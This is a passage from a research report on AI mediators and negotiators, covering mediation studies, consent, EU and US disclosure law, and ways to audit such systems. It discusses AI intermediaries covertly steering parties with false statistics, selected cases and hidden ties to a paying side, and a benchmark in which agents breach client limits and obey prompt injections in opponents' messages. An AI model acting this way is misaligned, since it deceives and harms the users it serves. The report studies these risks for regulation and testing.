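A second part of the Maryland research, in which observers recorded what mediators did and then followed the cases, is more useful for judging AI intermediaries. The Maryland Judiciary's *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* distinguishes *eliciting*, where the mediator asks the parties to suggest solutions and explain how they might work, from *offering*, where the mediator gives opinions, argues for their own solution or analyses the law.

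When mediators elicited more, parties were more likely to reach agreement and less likely to report pressure, and their cases were less likely to return to court within a year. Offering had no significant effect on the day of the mediation. Months later, however, parties whose mediators had offered more were less satisfied with the outcome and less likely to think it was working. Providers usually measure success with a survey at the end of the session, which would not have detected this later effect.

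The more time the parties spent in separate private meetings with the mediator, the more pressure they reported and the more often their cases returned to court.

The pattern was a little different in the 135 child custody cases covered by the Maryland Judiciary's *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation*. Sharing opinions and offering solutions had no clear effect, but directing did. Hostile court filings were more common over the next 12 months when mediators did more to enforce ground rules, explain one parent to the other or argue for one parent's ideas. Parents who spent more time in private meetings with the mediator were more likely to say that the mediator respected them and took no sides, but they also came away more hopeless and less convinced that they could work together. A party's good opinion of a mediator is therefore a poor guide to what the mediation has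 done.

An AI mediator such as Adri holds private chats and makes its own proposals, which puts it nearer the offering and private-meeting end of this range. This is a fairly weak reason to expect its settlements to last less well, because the Maryland findings are correlations. A mediator may separate the parties because they are already shouting, and such cases would return to court more often under any mediator. A private chat at home may also feel different from being shut in a room at the courthouse.

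### What AI mediators have achieved so far

Yang and Nyarko's 87% acceptance rate for their AI system's revised deals on a web domain is based on 75 pairs, from a study of 344 negotiators. In nine pairs only one person accepted, and in one pair both refused. Satisfaction with the final agreement averaged 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 among people randomly assigned to negotiate without the system, a difference of 0.74 (uncertainty range 0.38 to 1.11).

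Yang and Nyarko point out that some of the gain may come from the attention people received in an interview, or from hearing the proposal described as good for both sides, since the other group had no interview. They measured satisfaction right after the talks. The domain name was fictional, so nobody had to transfer or pay for it, and they leave to later research whether people carry out the added terms and still value them.

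Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, studied an angrier dispute. Each of 164 people played an online seller arguing over a basketball jersey with a buyer played by an AI system. A refund, two hostile reviews and possible apologies were at stake. Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had another paid participant with no mediation training as the mediator, and some had no mediator.

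| Mediator | Disputes | Ended with someone walking away |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be chance. The study would have needed around 800 disputes in each group to reliably detect a real gap of seven points. The effects on the conversation were clearer. Sellers' messages became less negative after the AI mediator spoke, but not after the human one did. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides had different priorities, so that a trade could help both, disputes with an AI mediator also tended to produce more total value, though this result was borderline.

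AI mediators can calm people down and find terms they like. Both experiments were designed to provide these benefits honestly, but neither followed participants in the weeks afterward to see whether their settlements lasted. Hale and Gratch told the sellers which of the other parties had been AI systems only after the sellers had answered their last questions.

### Would a steered settlement fall apart?

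The argument that covertly influenced settlements will not last uses "consent" in a different sense in each of its two premises. The first is that mediated settlements last because the parties consent, and the second is that covert influence spoils consent.

McEwen and Maiman have in mind what this report will call *felt consent*, a party's belief that the decision was hers and that she could have said no. Covert influence undermines *informed consent*, which also requires her to know facts about the intermediary that bear on her decision, such as whom it is working for. If Mara never finds out that the mediator had secret instructions, her felt consent is unaffected, and she will feel as responsible for the settlement, and as embarrassed to go back on it, as if the mediator had been honest.

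McEwen and Maiman also suggest a practical way to test whether a process allows meaningful consent, by checking whether people in it sometimes refuse. The Maine mediations passed, since about 35% ended without agreement. Covert persuasion can pass too, since in the experiment with sponsored books, most people whose assistant concealed its persuasion still chose a book it was not promoting. The test can detect coercion but not a hidden purpose, because someone who is free to refuse an offer can still be badly misinformed about it.

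Steering may even make a settlement more durable. Mara was steered, but Delta has to pay, and it got a bargain. Wissler found that defendants paid a larger share of what they owed when the sum was smaller, both in dollars and as a proportion of the claim. In Maine, when an agreement gave the plaintiff 45% or less of the claim, only 6% of defendants paid nothing. Mara's $48,000 is 48% of her claim, and businesses were better payers than individuals. A mediator that secretly pushed claimants to accept less could therefore have an excellent compliance record, which its provider could advertise.

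It might also have satisfied claimants. Wissler found that people's opinion of an outcome was much more closely related to how it compared with their expectations (a correlation of 0.71) than to the share of the claim they won (0.23), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. An intermediary that tells Mara her claim is weak before she sees the offer lowers the standard by which she will judge it. Wissler warns that litigants' satisfaction may reflect lowered expectations, or not knowing what they are entitled to.

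The prediction seems more plausible when the steered party is the one paying. If a mediator talks a tenant into agreeing to pay $900 when a judge would have awarded $500, she is more likely to default. But she would default mainly because she would struggle to raise $900, and a tenant who had agreed to the same sum with full information might default too.

If Mara learns of the secret instructions, she has a reason to stop thinking of the decision as her own, and she may feel much less pressure to stand by it. Some readers in the book experiment gave up their book when they learned it was sponsored. But a settlement is harder to give up than a book, and cancelling could leave Mara worse off, so she might keep the money even if she is furious.

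### Why a lasting settlement proves little

Suppose an AI mediator has steered one in ten of the claimants who settled through it, and that 79% of its honest settlements stay out of court for a year, as Charkoudian and colleagues estimated for mediated agreements in Maryland. Suppose also that one in twenty of the steered claimants finds out within the year, and half of those go to court. Then about 77% of the steered settlements stay out of court as well. If all we know about a settlement is that it has lasted a year, the chance that it was steered is

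(0.10 × 0.77) / (0.10 × 0.77 + 0.90 × 0.79) ≈ 9.8%.

Before we know whether a settlement lasted, the chance that it was steered is 10%. Even if half of the steered claimants found out, and half of those went to court, the chance that a settlement that lasted the year was steered would fall only to about 7.7%. If payers are more reliable when they have got a bargain, so that 85% of steered settlements last the year, the chance rises to 10.7%, and durability would be very slight evidence of steering.

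A settlement's collapse is not much better evidence about consent. In Maine, 90% of businesses paid their mediated agreements in full, compared with 73% of individuals, probably because individuals had less money rather than because they had consented less.

The legal test of Mara's consent is how she came to agree, not how long the settlement has lasted. If she never learns what happened, her settlement could be voidable and still last for the rest of her life. The American rule may stop her from cancelling once an innocent Delta has paid, but even under that rule the payment is not proof that she chose freely.

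As with affirmation, the influenced party's later conduct is good evidence of consent only if she knows that the intermediary covertly influenced her. If she doesn't know, two years without an objection don't show that she decided to keep the agreement.

### An experiment on steering and durability

To find out whether steering makes settlements fail sooner, researchers would need to control which claimants are steered and when they find out. They could randomly assign disputes to an honest AI mediator or one secretly instructed to favour the payer. The payer would owe monthly instalments for a year, and the claimant could apply to reopen the deal at any time for a small fee. The researchers would tell half the claimants in each group how their mediator had been instructed after three months, and the rest at the end of the year.

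Claimants with an honest mediator would also need a message confirming that the mediator had no secret instructions. Otherwise the researchers could not tell whether people had reacted to the steering or just to a reminder that they could reopen the deal.

If felt consent is what makes settlements last, steered and honest settlements should last equally well until the message arrives, and only the steered ones should fail more often afterwards. If steered settlements failed more often even among claimants who didn't know about the steering, something besides felt consent would be affecting how long they last. For instance, people might sense that a deal is bad without knowing why.

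Steered claimants would settle for less, which would complicate the comparison because low settlement amounts affect payment on their own. A fifth group could deal with an AI negotiator that openly worked for the payer and bargained hard. If its settlements were just as low but held up better after the message, the secrecy would explain the difference, not the amount.

This would have to be a large experiment. To detect a drop in the settlement survival rate from 80% to 70%, researchers would need about 290 settlements in each group. If half of the disputes settled, roughly as in Hale and Gratch's experiment, five groups would require about 2,900 disputes.

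The researchers would have to put up the money at stake themselves and, at the end, compensate anyone the mediator had steered into a worse deal. Real claims would make a more convincing test, but it would be wrong to trick people into giving up part of what they are owed to see how long they accept the result. The nearest ethical substitute may be to wait until a provider is caught covertly steering claimants, then compare the settlements of those who have been notified with the settlements of those who have not yet heard.

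## What should be disclosed, and what counts as consent

Waiting for someone to catch a provider steering claimants does not help the people it has already steered. The usual alternative is to require AI negotiators to disclose facts about themselves before anyone signs. But "transparency" can mean disclosing any of several facts, and some of them would not help Mara.

### Five things an AI negotiator could disclose

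An AI intermediary could tell Mara that it is an AI, whom it serves, who pays its provider, what it has been instructed to achieve, and which methods it may use. The table shows whether each disclosure, if true and complete, would reveal how she was steered.

| Disclosure | A. Delta's own AI | B. Her assistant, whose provider has a deal with Delta | C. Shared mediator with secret instructions | D. Shared mediator with a tendency from training |
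|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is an AI | No | No | No | No |
| Whom it serves | No, she knows | Only if the answer covers the provider's deal | Only if the answer covers the instructions | No |
| Who pays | No | Yes | Only if companies like Delta pay the provider | No |
| What it must achieve | No, this is obvious | Yes, if the deal shaped its instructions | Yes | No |
| Which methods it may use | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |

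Mara can know that she is talking to an AI without knowing its purpose or method. A requirement to disclose whom the assistant acts for is easy to evade, because the assistant can truthfully say that it acts for Mara, its user, while its provider earns money from Delta. Payments are harder to describe misleadingly, and the provider's accounts will usually record them.

Only the last disclosure would expose Delta's own AI, and it would have to be detailed to do so. A notice such as "Claimants lost most of the cases this system will show you" would undo most of the effect of showing those cases, so Delta is unlikely to volunteer it.

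None of the five exposes the mediator that learned to favour quick settlements, because nobody instructed it to. Its provider would have to disclose what the system does in practice, for instance that claimants who use it settle for 8% less than similar claimants who use a human mediator.

### What people must be told

The EU's AI Act covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. The act and its July 2026 amendment are both in force, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Article 50(1) requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), this duty took effect on 2 August 2026, the day the Commission's AI Office and national authorities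 began enforcing the act. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that an AI agent that negotiates or concludes contracts must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. Article 50(1) mentions only the disclosure that it is artificial. The requirement to disclose whom it represents is the Commission's interpretation, and the guidelines do not bind courts. The Commission approved their content in July, but its cover note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), postponed their formal application until every translation was ready.

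Under the guidelines, one prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but reminders are probably necessary where people are more easily misled, as in legal assistance and complaints handling. A notice buried in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". The system must also identify itself if someone asks.

Article 50(1) has a large gap, however. It does not apply if a member of Delta's staff properly reviews the system's messages and sends them personally, even though Mara reads the same misleading selection of cases. It also does not cover exchanges between two AI agents if no person is meant to see the output, although an agent should still identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.

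A shared mediator may face further duties later, because the act's list of high-risk systems includes some that help apply the law to facts in alternative dispute resolution. That might cover a mediator that estimates Mara's odds at trial. The requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*.

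American state laws generally require less. California's 2018 bot law prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence their vote. Clear disclosure is a defence, and settling a legal claim may not count as a purchase or sale. Maine's 2025 law requires a notice when a reasonable consumer might think a chatbot used in trade is human. Utah's law, as amended in 2025, requires businesses to answer consumers who clearly ask whether they are dealing with AI. It also requires people in licensed occupations to disclose their use of AI without being asked in high-risk interactions, which can include legal or financial advice. None of the three laws requires a provider to disclose who pays it or what its system's objectives are.

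### Europe's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has prohibited some manipulation outright since February 2025, with a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on intimate images made without consent. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

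The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains how the Commission reads the ban on manipulation. All of the following must be true:

1. Someone put the AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques were meant to distort a person's behaviour materially, or had that effect. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
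4. That decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to. Financial harm counts.
5. There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

The ban does not require that the provider intended to manipulate anyone, despite the word "purposefully". It can therefore cover a mediator's learned tendency to manipulate, unless the result was incidental and the provider took appropriate steps to prevent it. The person's knowledge of the technique does not excuse the provider if the person could not resist it.

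If Delta told its system to quote a false 40% success rate, it clearly used a deceptive technique. But if the system invented the figure, the Commission does not treat this as a prohibited practice when the provider has warned that it can happen. So a warning that "this assistant can make mistakes" may be a strong defence under the ban, even though it is a weak defence to misrepresentation. Mara could therefore have the right to cancel her contract even if nobody had broken the ban.

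The harm requirement is the hardest to meet. Mara got $12,000 less than an even split but $3,000 more than a trial was worth to her, and a regulator would have to decide which comparison to use. Scale and cumulative effects are relevant, but the Future of Privacy Forum reports that the effect on each individual must also be significant. A mediator that costs thousands of people a few hundred dollars each might fall outside the ban, even if the total is large.

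### Does breaking the ban undo the contract?

The AI Act provides for fines and lets people complain to a regulator, but it does not specify what happens to a contract produced by prohibited manipulation. Lombardi (2026) argues in *Regulating AI-powered consumer contracts* that a failure to comply with AI or privacy law can make a consumer contract void or unenforceable. That may be true under some national laws, but the AI Act does not establish it. Lombardi describes article 71 of the Act as a liability rule, but it sets up a database of high-risk systems.

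Under older consumer law, a practice can be unfair without making the contract invalid. Article 3(2) of the EU's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* does not affect national rules on the validity of contracts. In *Pereničová* (2012), a lender had understated the annual cost of a loan, and the EU's Court of Justice held that finding this practice unfair did not directly affect whether the contract was valid. Legislators later added article 11a, which requires countries to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract. If Mara's claim is about something she bought from Delta as a consumer, article 11a may be more useful to her than the AI Act.

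Otherwise the answer depends on national law. In Germany, a transaction that violates a statutory prohibition is void unless the statute implies something else, but courts usually uphold a contract if the prohibition applies to only one party. Under article 3.3.1 of the UNIDROIT Principles, if the violated rule does not specify the consequences, the parties can use whatever contractual remedies are reasonable in the circumstances.

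Making the settlement void would be a poor way to protect Mara, because Delta could also treat it as never having existed. If her main witness died a month later, Delta could rely on its own breach of the ban to demand its $48,000 back and fight a weakened claim. A court that wants to give the ban some effect in contract law should let only the influenced party cancel. It could also treat the breach as evidence of misrepresentation or undue influence, which would keep the existing protection for an innocent counterparty.

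### How much disclosure helps, and what it costs

In the experiment with sponsored books, readers chose promoted titles almost as often when they were labelled as when they were not. Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023), in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, give a similar warning about nudges. Uber used to tell drivers who might be about to stop work that they were, say, $6 short of earning $40. The target was arbitrary, but it made stopping feel like a loss. A driver might understand that the message was meant to keep them working and still keep driving.

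This raises the question of what disclosure is for. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, holds that hidden intent makes influence manipulative. On that view, a photograph of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet is not manipulative, because although it works on people's fear, anyone can see why it is there. A clear "Sponsored" label could likewise turn manipulation into open persuasion, even if it changed nobody's choice. Bermúdez and colleagues also ask whether the person can control or resist the influence. Their question seems more relevant to whether a contract should bind, since knowing about the influence doesn't help Mara if it works just as well on her anyway.

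Disclosure probably helps most before the conversation starts. If Mara learns that defendants pay an assistant's provider, she can choose another assistant, which is easier than discounting each piece of advice. Requiring providers to disclose such payments also makes it easier to prove that they lied about them. But disclosure can help the provider more than the user. If Mara clicks past a notice about the deal with Delta, the provider may have avoided a duty of loyalty while keeping most of its influence over her.

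Even disclosing only that a negotiator is an AI can worsen the deals it gets. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* by Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), 2,234 people played a game in which three players divided 12 points and any two of them could make a deal. All the players were human, but the screen identified some of them to their opponents as AI. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than those labelled as human. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, their first proposal of a round offered the "human" an average of 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4.

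Describing the AI as a delegate acting for a human barely changed the loss, which was £0.148 a round compared with £0.160 for an independent AI. The person whom the AI represents would bear that loss. If Mara can't afford a lawyer and sends an AI delegate to bargain for her, a rule requiring the AI to identify itself could lower her settlement.

The loss might be smaller in a dispute between two parties, because Delta cannot leave Mara out and settle with someone else. In deals that included them, players labelled as AI received about 12% less. The loss might also shrink as AI negotiators become normal, since groups labelled entirely as AI earned only about 5% less per player than groups labelled entirely as human. Until then, AI negotiators and the people behind them have a reason to hide that the negotiator is an AI, so a rule that depends on their honesty needs some way to catch those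 who hide it.

### Banning conduct

A ban on certain conduct applies whatever the system has disclosed. British consumer law lists 32 practices that are unfair "in all circumstances", according to the government guidance *Unfair commercial practices*. A similar list for AI negotiators could include inventing statistics, announcing false deadlines, presenting selected cases as typical, and using what one side said in confidence to help the other.

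Such a list improves on article 5(1)(a) because a provider can check its system against the list before release, and a regulator does not have to prove significant harm. It also protects Mara when she is too tired to read notices. But models find tactics that nobody thought to list. The assistants in the book experiment did well by attaching warnings to rival books, and each warning may have been fair. A list would catch the false statistic and probably the selected cases, but it would have trouble with a genuine offer that arrives at eleven at night.

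A general ban on exploiting people's weaknesses would cover the late offer, but it would also leave honest negotiators unsure what is allowed, since any offer might reach someone who is tired. It makes more sense to ban specific deceptions and deal with timing by giving people a right to wait.

### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty is broader than a disclosure requirement or a list of forbidden techniques, because it covers any tactic that serves somebody else's interests. It suits Mara's own assistant best. She would only have to show that the provider let Delta's interests shape her advice, without identifying a false statement or a forbidden technique.

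Scholars have long argued about whether technology companies can owe such a duty. Jack Balkin, an American law professor, proposed treating companies that people trust with sensitive information as *information fiduciaries*, which must not use that information against them. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that a for-profit company cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders, and that the label might do little except hold off stronger regulation. Andrew Tuch replied that fiduciaries often serve more than one person, and that Khan and Pozen confuse what a company owes with what its managers owe. Yang and Nyarko summarise this exchange to explain why they call their AI mediator an information fiduciary.

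Tuch is more persuasive about shareholders. A bank that manages a pension fund has shareholders too, and its directors don't betray them by making the bank obey trust law. Khan and Pozen's objection is stronger when the revenue depends on disloyalty. A provider that lets Delta pay for influence over claimants can't be loyal to those claimants and keep the income. But that is a better reason to prohibit the income than to give up on loyalty. Their worry about regulation is more serious, since a provider could advertise its fiduciary duties for years if nobody could check whether it fulfilled them.

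Yang and Nyarko think the objection matters less for their own system, because it serves two people in one transaction and makes no money from their information. That is true of the experiment, but a commercial mediator that handles hundreds of disputes involving Delta and only one involving Mara has an obvious reason to keep Delta happy.

A shared mediator also can't be fully loyal to both sides. When Mara and Delta disagree only about price, every dollar it wins for her comes from Delta. But it can promise to keep each side's secrets, be impartial, and look for terms that help both, and the law should hold it to those promises.

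Delta's own system, on the other hand, should be loyal to Delta. Mara needs protection from its lies and a clear statement of whom it works for. Requiring it to look after her interests would be unreasonable, and nobody would use a negotiator that did so.

### What adequate consent requires

All three standards allow people to consent to some forms of AI influence. Consent to an intermediary's role is adequate if the party gives it beforehand, for a specific use, knowing the system's objective and whom it serves. She must also be able to withdraw before the result binds her, and must have a real way to refuse. A "decline" button doesn't give her one if pressing it ends the only affordable route to a settlement.

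The Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* describes a case that meets much of this test. A landlord wanted $550,000 from a lease guarantor, who would pay no more than $120,000. When the talks stalled, the mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT what figure to propose, and it suggested $275,000, half the claim. Without revealing the number, he asked the lawyers whether their clients would agree to accept ChatGPT's figure if they remained deadlocked. Both sides agreed, then went back to negotiating, apparently because neither wanted to leave the decision to a chatbot. They settled at $270,000. They asked what ChatGPT's figure had been only after signing, and both remained satisfied.

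ChatGPT's figure therefore never bound anyone, but the prospect of it influenced both sides. The influence was open, because the parties knew what the hidden number was for. They had agreed through their lawyers to use it on one question, and could avoid it by settling on their own.

The weak point is that Sankary already had the figure when he asked for consent. He thought it was more than the tenant's side would pay, so he knew roughly whom the procedure would favour. A less scrupulous mediator could ask a chatbot several times, keep the answer he liked, and only then propose that both sides trust it. It would be better to get consent and agree on the question and the facts that go into it before asking the chatbot, since different prompts can easily produce different figures.

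The case also shows why consent to a procedure like this should be revocable until the mediator reveals the result, but not after. If either side could back out after seeing the figure, the low bidder would reject any high number and the high bidder would reject any low one.

### Advice, delay and double approval

American law already sets a demanding standard of consent for one kind of settlement. Under the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act (1990), an employer that offers a departing worker severance pay in return for giving up age discrimination claims must advise the worker in writing to consult a lawyer. The worker has at least 21 days to consider the offer and seven days to revoke after signing. In *Oubre v. Entergy Operations* (1998), the employer had given Dolores Oubre only 14 days to decide and no time to change her mind. The Supreme Court let her sue for age discrimination even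 though she had kept the $6,258 she received. Unlike the AI Act, the 1990 statute itself specifies how a violation affects the contract.

Independent advice is the best safeguard against a false statistic or a disloyal assistant, provided the adviser has no link to the provider. The steps that banks must take under *Etridge* are a reasonable model. The difficulty is cost. Suppose a lawyer charges Mara $500, would certainly spot the false 40%, and could then get her $60,000. The advice is worth buying for that reason alone if the chance that someone has steered her is above

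$500 / $12,000 ≈ 4.2%.

If steering would cost her only $1,500, the chance would have to exceed 33%. Requiring advice therefore makes sense for large claims but could easily cost more than it saves for small ones.

A cooling-off period is cheaper, and it would help Mara if she accepted an offer late at night, but not if she relied on a false statistic or her assistant was disloyal. It also gives her a small advantage over Delta, because she can withdraw if new evidence helps her claim. A short period limits that advantage. Delta could also delay payment until the period ends, so that neither side relies on the deal too early.

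Adri requires both parties' approval, but this protects them less than it seems to. Approval was a better safeguard in Yang and Nyarko's experiment because people could compare the proposal with a deal they already had. Mara has to compare her proposal with a trial, and the mediator has told her what to expect from a trial.

### Can anyone consent to being manipulated?

Consent to covert influence seems to require something between full disclosure and none. If Mara knows exactly how and why an AI system is influencing her, the influence is no longer covert, but if she knows nothing about it, it is hard to see what she has agreed to. People often give consent that falls in between. For example, patients join drug trials knowing that they may get a placebo and that nobody will tell them until the end. They agree to a known kind of deception, for a purpose they understand, and can leave.

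Cohen describes an app that helps people quit smoking through peer pressure and emotional appeals. The app may exploit its users' weaknesses, but she classes it as persuasion because they know it is trying to influence them and they share its goal. Mara could similarly tell her assistant that she tends to get stubborn, and that if Delta offers more than $55,000, it should press her hard to accept, using whatever emotional arguments work. If it later reminds her at a low moment how much she dreads testifying, it is carrying out her own plan. She should be able to cancel the instruction, though perhaps only after a night's sleep, since she gave it to guard against her own temper.

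By contrast, a clause in which Mara "agrees that the service may use persuasive techniques to facilitate resolution" does not state any purpose of hers or limit the methods. Cohen argues that manipulation wrongs people even when it is well meant, because it deprives them of the chance to reflect on the manipulator's aims and pursue their own. If Mara agrees to this clause, she gives up that chance without being told what the service's aims are.

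The law is stricter still in some cases. The EU's new ban on intimate images does not apply if there is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" consent from the person shown. The ban on harmful manipulation has no such exception, so a signed form would not make a prohibited technique lawful. Courts are also reluctant, as in *Sabo*, to let a contract's wording protect someone who obtained the contract by fraud. Mara can agree to an assistant that pushes her, or to a mediator that keeps a number secret. But a general clause should not count as her consent to a false account of her chances or to an adviser secretly working for Delta.

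## How compliance can be checked

Mara cannot tell from her chat whether a provider is keeping its promises, and people rarely notice steering while it is happening. Someone else has to check, using the records of her case, tests of the system, or both.

### What the records should contain

The most important records are the instructions the provider gave the system, the exact version of the model, and the full conversation, including what a shared mediator discussed privately with Delta. Providers update their models often, so an investigator who tests the current version may learn little about the one Mara used. If the system showed her selected cases, the investigator also needs the list it selected them from.

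Even a complete transcript may not show whether a conversation harmed the user. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), an AI shopping assistant asked one question, and then a separate program that did not know who the sponsor was recommended a product. Two simulated shoppers could both truthfully answer that comfort mattered more to them than battery life, and both would get the more comfortable headphones. Their transcripts would be identical, even though the headphones suited one shopper and the other cared most about a feature the question had left out. Mara's assistant could likewise ask whether she would prefer a quick settlement to a public trial, and never ask how long she could wait for a better offer.

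A provider that has steered Mara also has a reason to edit the records. One safeguard is a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. When Mara signs, the provider could deposit a hash of each record with a neutral body. Mara and Delta would keep their own chats, and the provider would keep the instructions. The neutral body would never see the contents, but anyone could later check whether a record had changed since the signing.

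Fingerprints do not prove that a record was true when it was made. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signed records of exchanges with AI services, acknowledges that its records cannot rule out hidden prompts. A signature proves that the company signed the record, but if the company is dishonest, the record may still be false.

### The Legal Context Protocol

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that has administered disputes since 1926, is already promoting fingerprints for deals between AI agents. AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, published in June 2026, describes an open standard that works as follows:

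1. Before committing to a deal, an agent retrieves the terms and checks them against the fingerprint quoted for that deal.
2. If the agent goes ahead, the payment record includes the fingerprint.
3. Each side keeps its own copy of the terms.
4. In a later dispute, either side can recalculate the fingerprint from its copy and compare it with the one in the payment record.

The protocol could prevent some disputes. In AAA's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, the association's president, Bridget McCormack, describes a manufacturer whose purchasing agent accepts a harsh indemnity clause because of a configuration error. The agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend. By the time anyone notices, the company has accepted goods and paid invoices, which may count as approving the terms. The protocol would settle which terms are in dispute, but it would not free the company from them.

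The AAA says the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". McCormack adds that it does not deal with invented facts, an agent's authority, or whether one side has better AI than the other. In Mara's case, the protocol would prove that she agreed to $48,000, which nobody disputes, but not how she came to agree. A draft of the specification, Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, requires only a link to the terms and makes the fingerprint optional.

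The same method would help Mara more if it also covered the mediator's instructions and chat logs. The AAA argues that no single party or vendor should control the standard, because otherwise enforcement becomes "an argument about whose records to believe". That reasoning applies at least as strongly to records of the mediator's behavior.

### Proving which code ran

*Hardware attestation* makes it harder for a provider to deposit one set of instructions and run another. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The provider runs its program in a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot read or change. When the program loads, the hardware calculates its fingerprint, and later signs a statement containing that fingerprint and a second one for the user's message and the reply. The user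 checks the signature and compares the program's fingerprint with the published version's.

Jin and colleagues' check caught all 210 of their simulated attempts to alter the program, the reply or the signed statement. The sealed system took about a third longer to respond. A suitable machine cost 19 cents an hour to rent, which is 18.5 times the price of an ordinary one but negligible in a $100,000 dispute.

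However, *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) warns that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". If the mediator has instructions to favour low settlements, attestation proves only that it ran with those instructions. Jin and colleagues' proof would not show even that, because it covers only a public safety filter. The developer's own agent and its instructions stay secret and are not part of the fingerprint. Jin and colleagues' agent also used another company's model over the internet, so the hardware could not verify the model. *VET Your Agent* (2025) finds that no single kind of proof is enough for agents built this way.

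*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) comes closer to what Mara needs. It proposes fingerprinting the model, the prompt and the scoring rubric together, and linking that fingerprint to each grant application and its result in a signed record. An appeal board could then confirm that the agency used the approved version, without showing applicants a rubric they could exploit. Similarly, an auditor could read a mediator's instructions, approve them and publish their fingerprint. Mara's device would check the fingerprint before she started talking.

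Someone still has to read the instructions, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes having an AI auditor do this inside the sealed hardware so that the provider's code never leaves it. The user then has to trust the AI auditor's judgment. Zero-knowledge proofs would let the user rely on mathematics instead of trusting the hardware, but Bicakci considers them too computationally demanding for large language models at present.

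### Testing a delegate's duties

A model may ignore its instructions or have a tendency that nobody wrote down, so testers also need to observe what it does. They often use a second AI model to grade the results, but a grade can miss harm to the user. Li's AI judge assessed 20 conversations in which the assistant had deliberately avoided asking about a rival product's main strength. It rated every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, though five left the simulated shopper clearly worse off. The judge flagged the one-sided questions in a separate score.

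*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a benchmark that calculates its headline score without an AI judge. Each of its 1,764 scenarios gives an AI agent a simulated client. One client, Ethan, has a hospital bill of $5,450. His agent may agree to pay up to $2,650 without asking him, must ask him before agreeing to anything between that and $3,600, and may never agree to more. It must also get his permission before sharing his pay stubs, and must not mention his inheritance.

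The limits are numbers, and the secrets are distinctive pieces of text, such as the inheritance of $41,730, so an ordinary program can search the log for three kinds of breach:

- **Loyalty:** the agent accepted terms worse than the client's limit.
- **Authority:** it made a deal or shared a document without the approval it needed.
- **Confidentiality:** it told the other side a secret or the client's limit.

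Liu counts a *faithful success* only if the agent reached the right outcome, which is sometimes to walk away, and committed none of these breaches. The benchmark measures candour and diligence separately and leaves them out of the headline score.

The opposing negotiator follows fixed rules, so every agent faces the same opponent. If an agent reveals its client's limit, the opponent offers exactly that amount and stops conceding. A simple rule-based agent written for the benchmark achieved faithful success in 92% of the test scenarios and won an average of 70% of the available gain. When Liu added one sentence revealing the client's limit, the gain fell to zero.

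Among 17 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are public), faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%. Models that reached more deals also tended to represent their clients more faithfully, with a rank correlation of 0.90. However, the deal rate is not a reliable check on compliance, because 48% of the 13,755 agreements involved at least one breach. Even the most faithful model breached a duty in 18% of its agreements. About 29% of the agreements with a breach were still better than the client's limit, so a client can be pleased with the price even when the delegate was unfaithful.

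When the opponent's messages contained hidden instructions, the agents also followed them in 5% to 57% of negotiations. One agent gave a client's passport number and home address in response to a fake "compliance check". Delta could therefore try to steer Mara's assistant without a deal with the assistant's provider.

The scenarios are artificial, and Liu did not test the leading commercial models. A bigger problem for Mara is that an agent cannot change a simulated client's mind. If her assistant persuaded her to lower her limit from $55,000 to $48,000 and then accepted $48,000 for her, the agreement would meet her new limit and pass the loyalty check. To detect covert influence, testers need a simulated client who can be persuaded, and they should compare the agreement with what she would have wanted had she known her true odds.

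### The swap test

A *swap test* checks whether a hidden commercial tie affects the settlement. A tester replays the same dispute many times, changing only which side has a tie to the mediator's provider. In half the runs the provider works for Delta, and in the other half it works for, say, Mara's trade union. If the mediator ignores the tie, the average settlement should be the same in both halves, apart from chance.

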